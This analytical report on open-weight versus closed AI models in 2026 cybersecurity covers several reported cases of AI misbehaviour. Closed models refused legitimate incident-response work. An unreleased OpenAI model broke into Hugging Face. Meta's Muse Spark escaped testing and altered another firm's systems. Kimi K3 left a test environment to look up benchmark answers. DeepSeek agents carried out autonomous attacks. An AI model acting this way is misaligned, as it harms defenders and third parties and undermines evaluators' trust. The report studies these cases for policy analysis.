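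Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours, when such work usually takes days. Because the model ran in-house, the analysis didn't send any of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

The comparison of hours with days is between AI and the usual way of doing this work, not between GLM-5.2 and a closed model. If Claude had done the whole job, it would presumably have taken hours too. The open model's advantages were that it didn't refuse the work and that the data stayed in-house.

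### What the retellings got wrong

Some reports gave GLM-5.2 too much credit. Forlini wrote that Hugging Face had used the Chinese model "to detect the attack and understand its scope", but only the part about scope matches the company's account. The headline of Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* could easily suggest that the model had fought off the intruder. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* distinguished detection from investigation.

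Hugging Face doesn't claim that GLM-5.2 stopped the attack. Its staff were already removing the intruder when they recovered some of the logs from an outside machine that the intruder had used as a base. OpenAI likewise credits Hugging Face's security team and its agents with detecting and stopping the activity, and mentions open models only in connection with the forensic work.

Much of the recovery relied on more ordinary measures. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists the steps that worked as replacing credentials on a large scale, replacing servers instead of repairing them, and reconstructing the timeline with AI. Rob T. Lee, one of the post-mortem's authors, wrote for the SANS Institute that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The models had left pieces of benchmark code all over its systems, and staff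 couldn't tell these from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence, so even with GLM-5.2's help, the company had to throw out many machines that may have been fine.

Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, made a different claim, that switching to GLM-5.2 "delayed their response." Any time the staff spent on blocked requests was a delay, but Hugging Face didn't say how long this took, and the whole analysis still took only hours. The refusals probably did little harm here, but they could do much more to a company that had no other model to use.

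Political retellings of the incident went further than Hugging Face did. David Sacks argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. GLM-5.2 rarely refused the hacking tasks that the British AISI gave it, so Sacks's argument would leave very little reason to limit American models on hacking. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its feedback to the developers. It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

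### Whether vetted access would have been enough

The machine-learning researcher Andreas Kirsch objected that vetted access to closed models already existed and that Hugging Face had not arranged it. If so, the incident shows a gap in the company's preparations more than a need for open weights.

OpenAI had already launched a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 to reduce friction for defenders. In April it added a model with fewer restrictions after some of its partners complained of refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic started its Cyber Verification Program the same month. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) ran into one of Claude's blocks in the morning and had Anthropic's approval by the afternoon.

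Approval would have solved only part of Hugging Face's problem. PromptArmor points out that Anthropic's programme covered its Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable 5, and that security teams reported blocks even on the models with relaxed safeguards. With approval, Hugging Face would probably have got more help from Opus but no more from Fable. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media about staying with the older Opus 4.6 because the newer models refused requests. That option is available only while Anthropic offers the older model.

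Defenders of open weights have several replies to Kirsch, one of which is that approval may come too late. "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is," Lee wrote. Anthropic now aims to decide on applications for incident response work within two days, and OpenAI's models were inside Hugging Face's production systems for about that long. But a company can apply for access in advance, just as it can set up a model in advance, which weakens this reply. Open models have the advantage when a company has done neither. Hugging Face admitted that it had not anticipated the refusals, yet it could still switch to GLM-5.2 during the incident. Delangue told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission."

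Vetting may also favour large and well-connected firms, and most victims of hacking are not on lists of approved users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that the company had just extended it to more than 200 companies and governments.

Running a large open model isn't easy for a small firm, which may lack Hugging Face's hardware and expertise. Tom's Hardware puts GLM-5.2 at about 744 billion parameters and says it needs a cluster of business-grade processors or a workstation with a lot of memory. Even with each parameter compressed to four bits, the weights would fill about 370 gigabytes. One commenter under Hugging Face's announcement asked what "the little guys and gals" were supposed to do. Another answered that four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's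 small desktop AI computers, could run the model at a bearable cost.

A firm without the machines to run GLM-5.2 itself can pay Z.ai to run it for about $1.40 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for Claude Opus 4.8. But the firm would then be sending its logs to a company in Beijing and would lose the privacy that Hugging Face valued.

Smaller models might suit these firms better. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* describes a method that uses a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The researchers fine-tuned the model on an ordinary graphics processor in about eight hours, and it beat leading closed models in their tests. This is a research result, and planning a response is a different task from deciphering an intruder's code, but it suggests that some useful defensive work doesn't need anything like Hugging Face's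 resources.

Privacy seems to me the wrong thing to concede to the closed services, and it is the reply that vetting does least to answer.

Investigators' logs can contain passwords and customers' records. In July, users of Fable 5 had to let Anthropic log their interactions and have people review them, according to PromptArmor, and many organisations couldn't accept that for this kind of material. Anthropic still requires data retention for participants in its cyber verification scheme, with exemptions for some organisations, according to its current guide, *Cyber Verification Program*. It plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control, but the model would still run on someone else's servers.

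In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia writes that privacy is probably the biggest reason for forensic investigators to run models locally. Other reasons are lower costs on large volumes of data and freedom from content restrictions. DeGrazia teaches a course on this, and so has an interest in promoting local models, but doesn't recommend relying only on them. Investigators can use a commercial model for one part of a case and a local one for another.

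### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme by July 21, the day OpenAI took responsibility for the attack. Martin wrote in The Record that this would let Hugging Face use OpenAI's leading models without the restrictive safety filters. The gesture was sensible, although the refusals that Hugging Face later described in detail had come from Anthropic's models.

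Both laboratories then relaxed their safeguards for vetted defenders more generally. In August, OpenAI split its Daybreak security programme into two tiers. The defensive tier, Daybreak Blue, gives approved users general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards against hacking, according to The Next Web. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* lists the tier's intended uses as including malware analysis and incident response, the work Hugging Face had been trying to do.

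On August 21, Anthropic promised vetted defenders fewer blocks in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). On October 6, it replaced its single level of access with three. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis and includes the Mythos models. Individuals can apply if they have a paid plan and a government identity document, which weakens the complaint that access favours large firms. The complaint still applies to the two higher levels, which are for simulated attacks and open only to organisations.

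Anthropic warns that approved users may still have some permitted requests refused. It can also narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

It's hard to say how much the Hugging Face incident contributed to these changes. Both programmes were older than the incident and already growing, and Anthropic's August announcement doesn't mention it. The changes help only people who have applied, so a company that discovers a break-in before it has approval could meet much the same refusals that Hugging Face did. An approved company could probably now do most of the same investigation with a closed model, if it was willing to send its logs to the developer.

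### Do open models help defenders more than attackers?

Delangue's case for open models went beyond avoiding refusals. He called them the fastest way to give every defender the abilities that attackers have. That July, an industry letter supporting open weights similarly argued that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

The Hugging Face investigation is rather weak evidence for this. GLM-5.2 shortened the work after the break-in, and perhaps limited further damage by showing which credentials to replace, but it didn't prevent the break-in. One successful investigation also doesn't show how many attackers the same model has helped. The attacker in July was unusual too, since most criminals can't get a lab's unreleased model with its refusals reduced.

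There are better general reasons to expect defenders to gain. A company has its own source code and records, which outsiders usually lack, and can search for flaws before anyone attacks. Once a software maker has written a fix, it can send it to every customer at almost no cost.

But attackers benefit from the time it takes to install those repairs. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI's security work with its closed models found over 400 flaws that could give an intruder more control of a machine, all in the kernel (the central program) of a popular operating system. Defenders have to deal with all of them because an attacker may need only one. If OpenAI had published the weights of a model that could find these flaws, attackers and defenders could have started looking on the same day.

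This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations time to find and repair flaws before similar models reached everyone else. For finding flaws, that head start seems more valuable than immediate publication, at least if the vetted organisations look after the software everyone else uses. Anthropic has tried to widen the benefit with $35 million in credits for securing open-source projects. But the head start lasts only a few months if open models keep following as closely as AISI found.

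A head start matters much less once an intruder is inside. Investigators then need a model that will read the evidence immediately, preferably without sending it anywhere, and open weights have a real advantage. But not all security specialists see open weights as the main remedy. Nearly 150 of them signed Alex Stamos's letter in June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), and they wanted access to closed models restored.

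Anthropic published a reply to the industry letter by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He agreed with much of the letter, but thought it "at least as likely" that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence takes years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated the development of Covid-19 vaccines.

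Amodei runs a company that competes with open models, but his argument doesn't depend on that. Defenders can copy a software fix instantly, while a vaccine must be developed, tested and manufactured before billions of people can receive it. If attackers could use a model to make a biological weapon, giving every hospital the same model would not remove that delay. This is a good objection to the claim that openness always favours defenders, but it isn't evidence that any current open model can do what Amodei fears. He wanted testing before release to settle that question.

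A general-purpose model that is good at analyzing attack logs might also contain detailed knowledge of viruses, and a developer cannot publish its weights for forensic teams alone. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules, which could presumably let a developer leave the dangerous knowledge out of a release. Leaving out biology would not have hindered Hugging Face's investigators, but GLM-5.2 would have been useless to them without its knowledge of hacking.

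## Kimi K3 and the American dispute over Chinese open models

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, the day Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. No one was known to have used the model to cause harm, and outsiders couldn't download it yet. Within eleven days, officials had reportedly revived plans to ban Chinese open models, the White House had accused Moonshot of copying an American one, the Treasury secretary had threatened sanctions, and dozens of companies had signed a letter defending open weights. Disputes like this usually follow an incident. Because K3 had no known incident, both sides cited the attack on Hugging Face.

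### The launch

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) presents K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters and promises the weights by July 27. It acknowledges that K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but says K3 consistently beat the other models Moonshot tested. According to Gordon's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), Moonshot told the press that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5.

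Moonshot's announcement covered chip design, video editing and astrophysics at length but didn't mention any test of whether people could misuse the model. The closest it came was a warning about "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 might make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it met a small problem or an unclear instruction. Moonshot advised customers who needed firm limits to write them into the model's instructions.

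Demand for Kimi K3 was so high that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions within days, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights would let other companies run K3 on their own machines, so an open release also made commercial sense while Moonshot was short of chips. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism."

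### Reports of a ban

On July 20, Axios reported that the Trump administration was showing signs that it could ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025, the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List and had circulated draft rules that used its powers over supply chains. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office had also considered a public warning against Chinese models that year. Other officials who wanted to keep regulation light had stopped all of these efforts.

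Axios attributed the revival to the departure of some officials who had resisted restrictions, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, as well as to improvements in Chinese models and "fresh cybersecurity fears." One person familiar with the discussions expected something slower than a ban, such as government purchasing rules and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models. Another described a campaign to draw attention to possible backdoors, which are hidden behaviours a developer has planted in a model.

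K3's launch was poor evidence for most of this. It showed that a Chinese company could get close to the best American models, which matters a lot to anyone worried about competition with China, but it provided no evidence about backdoors. A model that writes good code is probably better at hacking than one that doesn't, but as of July 20 neither government had published a measurement of K3's hacking ability.

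### The distillation accusation

Two days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

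Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted chips. Stan (2026), in *White House*, quotes him as saying that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand," probably for training. The GB300 is an advanced Nvidia product that the United States bars companies from selling to Chinese firms.

CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government had learned about the distillation. An earlier accusation gives the charge some support. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to hold a combined total of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. But that accusation concerned older models. Because of the June withdrawal, Moonshot had less than three weeks of public access to Fable before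 announcing K3. A developer can add distilled data late in training, so the charge may well be true, but it seems unlikely that Fable accounts for most of what K3 can do.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* found support for the accusation in K3's uneven results. K3 did well on general tests and badly on hacking, as one might expect if Moonshot had trained it mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects. But this is weak evidence, because putting less effort into security training would produce the same pattern.

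China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and argued that distillation was common practice in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These two positions are a little hard to reconcile. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's.

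Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote that where distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (Axios). An official told Schwartz that the Commerce Department was formally investigating Chinese firms' access to chips, but that talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List were only preliminary (*U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*).

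The accusation that Moonshot used fraudulent accounts to copy Fable is not really an argument about open weights, because the wrong would be the same if Moonshot had kept K3 on its own servers. Kratsios praised ordinary distillation as a vital part of open innovation and condemned only the covert, industrial kind, which let the administration threaten Chinese companies while continuing to support open models. Releasing the weights does make the damage harder to undo, because Moonshot can't recall the copies others have downloaded. And if copying is a large part of how Chinese laboratories keep up, stopping it would give defenders more time before open models gain the abilities of the best closed ones.

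### The British and American evaluation

On July 23, the British AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the first government measurements of K3's hacking ability, based on two tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model is given a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. The stages are reaching the faulty code and causing a crash, reading and writing memory that should be off limits, taking control of what the program does next, and finally arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

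K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking in June. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3's points came from the earlier stages. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20.

In the other test, on the simulated company network, K3 got about halfway through the attack on average and completed it in one of ten attempts. From that one success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and had already given it access to the network.

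K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models' services to measure the most each model could do. A member of the public who asked Fable for the same help in July would have met Anthropic's filters. K3 might have been more useful than Fable to an attacker who couldn't get past those filters, even though it scored less than half as much.

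The results had other limits, and the institutes called them preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their usual tests. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. They also tested K3 four days before the planned release of its weights, when nobody had yet had a chance to fine-tune it for hacking. Anyone with enough hardware could do so after the release.

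The security company Irregular ran its own tests and found K3 considerably more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions. But it reported that neither model's research into software flaws led to an attack with a confirmed effect.

K3 added only a little to what people could already download and remained far behind the best closed models, which was a reason for less alarm about this release. But AISI warned that the growing abilities of open models created "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

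### The industry letter

Nvidia's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) appeared on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and critics including David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business.

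The signatories argued that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They said competition would spread the gains from AI beyond a few companies, and customers would control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. They asked the government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions."

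The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," because the developer loses control after release and modified copies are difficult to trace, but they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They added that closed models aren't safe by default either, since they can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect." They didn't name the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had taken responsibility for it three days earlier, and most readers in the industry probably made the connection.

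The letter doesn't mention China. Its arguments are about open weights in general, whereas the officials were considering measures against Chinese models. A government could restrict K3 and still encourage Meta and Nvidia to publish open models. But Axios had called powerful American alternatives "limited at best," so for many customers a ban on Chinese models would have removed most of the benefits the signatories described.

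The signatories also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms." This fits badly with their concession, because a government that waits for demonstrated harm can't reverse the release that caused it.

### Two uses of one attack

Elsewhere, opponents of a ban used the Hugging Face attack more explicitly. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary republished by ChinaTechNews, argued that the attack had complicated the claim that open models are riskier than closed ones, because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken in and Hugging Face had used a model from Beijing in its response. It added that an American ban would not stop the rest of the world from downloading the models.

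People worried about open weights instead treated the attack as a forecast of what anyone could do once open models caught up.

The opponents had the better evidence on the narrow question of whether to ban American businesses from using Chinese models. Such a ban could have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2, and it would not have affected OpenAI's models. The forecast about open models may still be right, but it is a reason to test them before release rather than a reason for Airbnb to stop using Qwen to answer customers.

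### Amodei's three proposals

Dario Amodei reached a similar conclusion about the ban in the statement Anthropic published on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good." He didn't mention the Hugging Face attack.

His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. He argued that this danger does not depend on whether models are published, since the most dangerous one might be a model that China trained in secret and gave only to its army. He also feared that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have dangerous aims of their own. He thought open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones in these ways, whatever country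 they came from. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not reduce these risks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

He also proposed that the United States stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He wanted it to deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thought could bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Finally, he proposed requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with exemptions for weaker ones from startups and universities.

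The first two measures are meant to slow Chinese laboratories down, and would do so whether or not those laboratories publish their weights. K3 doesn't clearly support either measure. If Kratsios was right, Moonshot obtained the chips despite the existing controls and the outputs despite Anthropic's attempts to block fraudulent accounts. This could be an argument for stricter enforcement or a sign that enforcement doesn't work very well.

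Mandatory testing is the only one of the three aimed at the release itself. Amodei admitted that it would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them. Without that agreement, a Chinese developer could publish the weights of a model that had failed an American test. The United States could then forbid American companies to use or host the model, but Amodei had just explained that forbidding businesses to use a model doesn't stop attackers.

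### The release and MacCarthy's case for review

Moonshot published K3's weights and technical report as promised, along with some of the software for running the model. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that the weights are on Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which had just been attacked, was therefore distributing the model at the centre of the dispute. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes the licence as restrictive.

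The White House finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models soon afterwards. The framework left open models out of the review and said that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." An unnamed person familiar with the discussions said that it relied on companies wanting the American government's goodwill, which China didn't care about. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models."

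Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thought the industry's campaign had gone too far. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he agreed that a ban would be terrible, but said this didn't exempt open models from the checks that apply to closed ones. He considers publishing the weights a business decision that doesn't reduce a developer's duty to control the risks.

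MacCarthy used Meta as an example. During security testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy thought it made no sense to exempt that version from testing just because its weights would be public. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), K3 left a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online, although MacCarthy says it did not break into anyone else's systems.

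A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy replied that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, by distilling or fine-tuning the models. This reply is weak because closed developers can cut off customers who do it. A better answer is to test open models without their safeguards, as the British and American institutes had tested the closed ones.

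MacCarthy wanted the government to ban models that fail review, because a review needs consequences. He compared this to gun control laws, which aren't useless just because some criminals still get guns. Most people download weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are within reach of American law. A banned model would remain available in the darker parts of the internet, but it would be less convenient to find and use.

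This is the best reply to Amodei's point about bad actors, because it shifts the ban from the businesses that use models to the companies that distribute and host them. Such a ban would work better against K3 than against a small model. Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems with 64 or more specialised processors, and few criminals own such a system, so they would have to rent one or steal access to it. They wouldn't need to do either for an image generator that fits on a laptop. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thought that controls could still work after publication if the government applied them at the right chokepoints.

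But a hacker could rent machines in a country that ignores the American ban, or pay Moonshot to run K3. MacCarthy accepted that foreign hosts were the real enforcement problem and, like Amodei, looked to an agreement with China to address it. He thought the United States would have more to bargain with if every model had to pass American tests to reach American customers, an approach Just Security had also recommended after K3's launch. He argued that the administration had given that leverage away by exempting open models.

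### What Washington and Beijing did

The United States had not imposed a general ban by November, when officials were discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI. It did order federal agencies to ban DeepSeek, according to an October headline on ChinaTechNews. That order covered only the government's own use of one company's products, and private firms could still download any model they chose.

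China also had reasons to hesitate about open weights. However, Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could easily stop Chinese companies from publishing them, so officials evidently hadn't considered the release of K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models brought Chinese technology into companies around the world, helped startups attract investors, and helped laboratories that lacked the chips to serve all their users. In a speech the day after K3's launch, Xi Jinping called for openness, but also for security, control and better protection against losing control of AI.

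Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because China already watches its internet closely, but he thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests might. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malware with AI, and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) says the draft cited the danger to critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems.

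The draft was still open for comment in late October. It's unclear whether the weights of a general-purpose model that is good at finding flaws would count as a restricted tool. If they did, the rule could affect open releases far more than anything Washington had done, because it would bind the Chinese developers directly.

### Did Moonshot's filtering work?

About a week after that proposal, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, and said it had reduced the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." It also argued that open models help organisations inspect software that nobody else checks.

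According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting flaws as training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage of training, when the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Maier says nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but this is a little generous to Moonshot if the model was practising security tasks.

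Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the removal. The company's internal test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution.

| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
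| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it reversed less than 10 points of the roughly 57-point gain in success rate from the additional training. The effect was probably small partly because Moonshot started from K3, which had already learned a good deal about software, and removed material only from the later training. The model's strong general programming skills probably explain much of the rest.

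Still, the comparison with DeepSeek makes the cut more significant than its size suggests. K3.1 Pro did slightly worse on this test than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, Constantin's other open example, but would have done better than it without the removal. If the test is fair, the cut reduced what the release added to the tools people could already download, which is what marginal risk measures. But the test was Moonshot's own, and users can train the published model on security material again.

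AISI published an independent evaluation, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), on December 8, a month after Moonshot released the weights. It reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old one. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. Neither model completed the hardest network.

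About five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected organisations only, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that matched it on these tests. AISI concluded that the lag between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same. K3.1 Pro is also evidence that open models can repeat the large jumps that closed ones made that spring, which AISI hadn't been able to predict in July.

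This result is compatible with Moonshot's stated aim, because Anthropic had stronger models by then and K3.1 Pro didn't extend the frontier. But it also shows that the aim offers little protection when the frontier moves so fast, because a developer can stay several months behind the best closed models and still release capabilities that a competitor had recently kept from the public.

AISI's test also can't show how much difference the filtering made, because AISI compared the released model with Claude rather than with the unfiltered version. Only Moonshot has that version, so its figure of 9.5 percentage points is the only public estimate of the effect.

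## Cyberattacks carried out with open models, 2025 and 2026

While American officials argued about what Kimi K3 might let attackers do, some attackers were already using other open-weight models. Such an attack counts against open weights only if investigators can show that an AI model did part of the work, identify the model, and show that the attacker depended on being able to download it. They have rarely done all three.

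### Two misleading cases from 2025

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, malware that hackers had emailed to Ukrainian government bodies. CERT-UA attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. LameHug sent written instructions to an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Coder, and ran the commands it returned, which gathered information about the infected computer and copied documents. Investigators could identify the model because the malware contained its name and the instructions.

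LameHug reached Qwen over the internet through Hugging Face's hosted service, so Hugging Face could have cut off the hackers' access. The public weights would have mattered if the hackers had installed Qwen on their own server, which they could have done but didn't. Qwen's contribution was modest, since a competent programmer could have written the same commands into the malware beforehand, although antivirus programs might then have recognised them more easily.

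Short news reports tend to leave out details about the model used in an attack. For example, Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) describes a November 2025 Google report on Russian military hackers who were using AI to write malware scripts aimed at Ukrainian targets, but doesn't indicate whether the model's weights were public.

PromptLock misled people in a different way, because it was a research project. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released three weeks earlier, to write scripts that searched, copied and encrypted files. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking, and cautioned that it looked like a proof of concept. Researchers at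 New York University then explained that they had built it to study how such ransomware might work, and had uploaded it while testing it.

PromptLock was a laboratory demonstration with no victims, though its design took advantage of public weights, which let an attacker run gpt-oss privately. LameHug had real targets but used a hosted model. Neither is therefore an example of a real attack made possible by downloadable weights.

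### TeamT5 and the Chinese state groups

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, said Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malware, NDTV reported in *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The groups mostly used DeepSeek, an open model that is less capable than some other models but cheaper to run, according to the summary of an August 24, 2026 Bloomberg report in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks*.

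TeamT5 compared the same groups before and after they adopted AI. If AI caused the whole increase, the effect is large, but the groups may have hired more people or received new orders in the meantime. A count of attacks also doesn't measure how many succeeded.

TeamT5 couldn't always identify which model a group had used, according to OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*. Some of the groups used Claude Code. By August TeamT5 had seen no attack with Kimi K3, but K3's weights had been public for only about a month.

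Users can set up Claude Code to work with another company's model, so its use in an attack doesn't show that a Claude model was involved. The security firm Deepwatch describes a campaign by suspected Chinese state hackers against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, including government systems. The hackers used DeepSeek V4 Pro for the reasoning and Claude Code to carry out the actions. If all the reasoning ran on DeepSeek's model, Anthropic may have had few or no requests to monitor, even though the attackers were using its software.

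Even where the hackers relied on DeepSeek's models, they may not have needed the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, but DeepSeek does, and presumably still would if it had never published a model. Chinese state groups could then have paid DeepSeek for the same help. Attacks may have increased mostly because China has cheap and fairly capable AI, in which case keeping the weights private would have done little to prevent the increase.

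### The hacker known as knaithe

The evidence about a Chinese-speaking hacker who used the names knaithe and KnYuan is unusually good. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained the hacker's configuration files, target lists and session records because the hacker's own AI agent had exposed them. When told to start a file server, the agent started it in a directory that held the files for the entire operation, and anyone on the internet could read them.

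The hacker used DeepSeek with Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model use a computer and run long tasks. In a session in May 2026, DeepSeek looked for computers running software with a known flaw, downloaded public attack code and tried it. When this failed, it researched other flaws by itself, chose a more promising target program and started again. It sampled about 100 of the roughly 25,000 Chinese systems running that program, checked about 40 of them and found three with vulnerable versions. DeepSeek's attack could not have worked on any of the three because their owners required users to log in.

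The autonomous attacks failed. Unit 42 thinks they came close, since weaker settings would have let DeepSeek in, and this seems fair. Its claim that DeepSeek did hundreds of hours of manual targeting work in minutes is less convincing, because a conventional scanner can also check the versions of 40 systems quickly. However, a scanner can't decide that one line of attack is hopeless and look for a better one.

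The hacker also attacked by hand, with more success, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, presents the data theft as a result of the AI-driven attacks using DeepSeek, whereas Unit 42 attributes it to the manual attacks.

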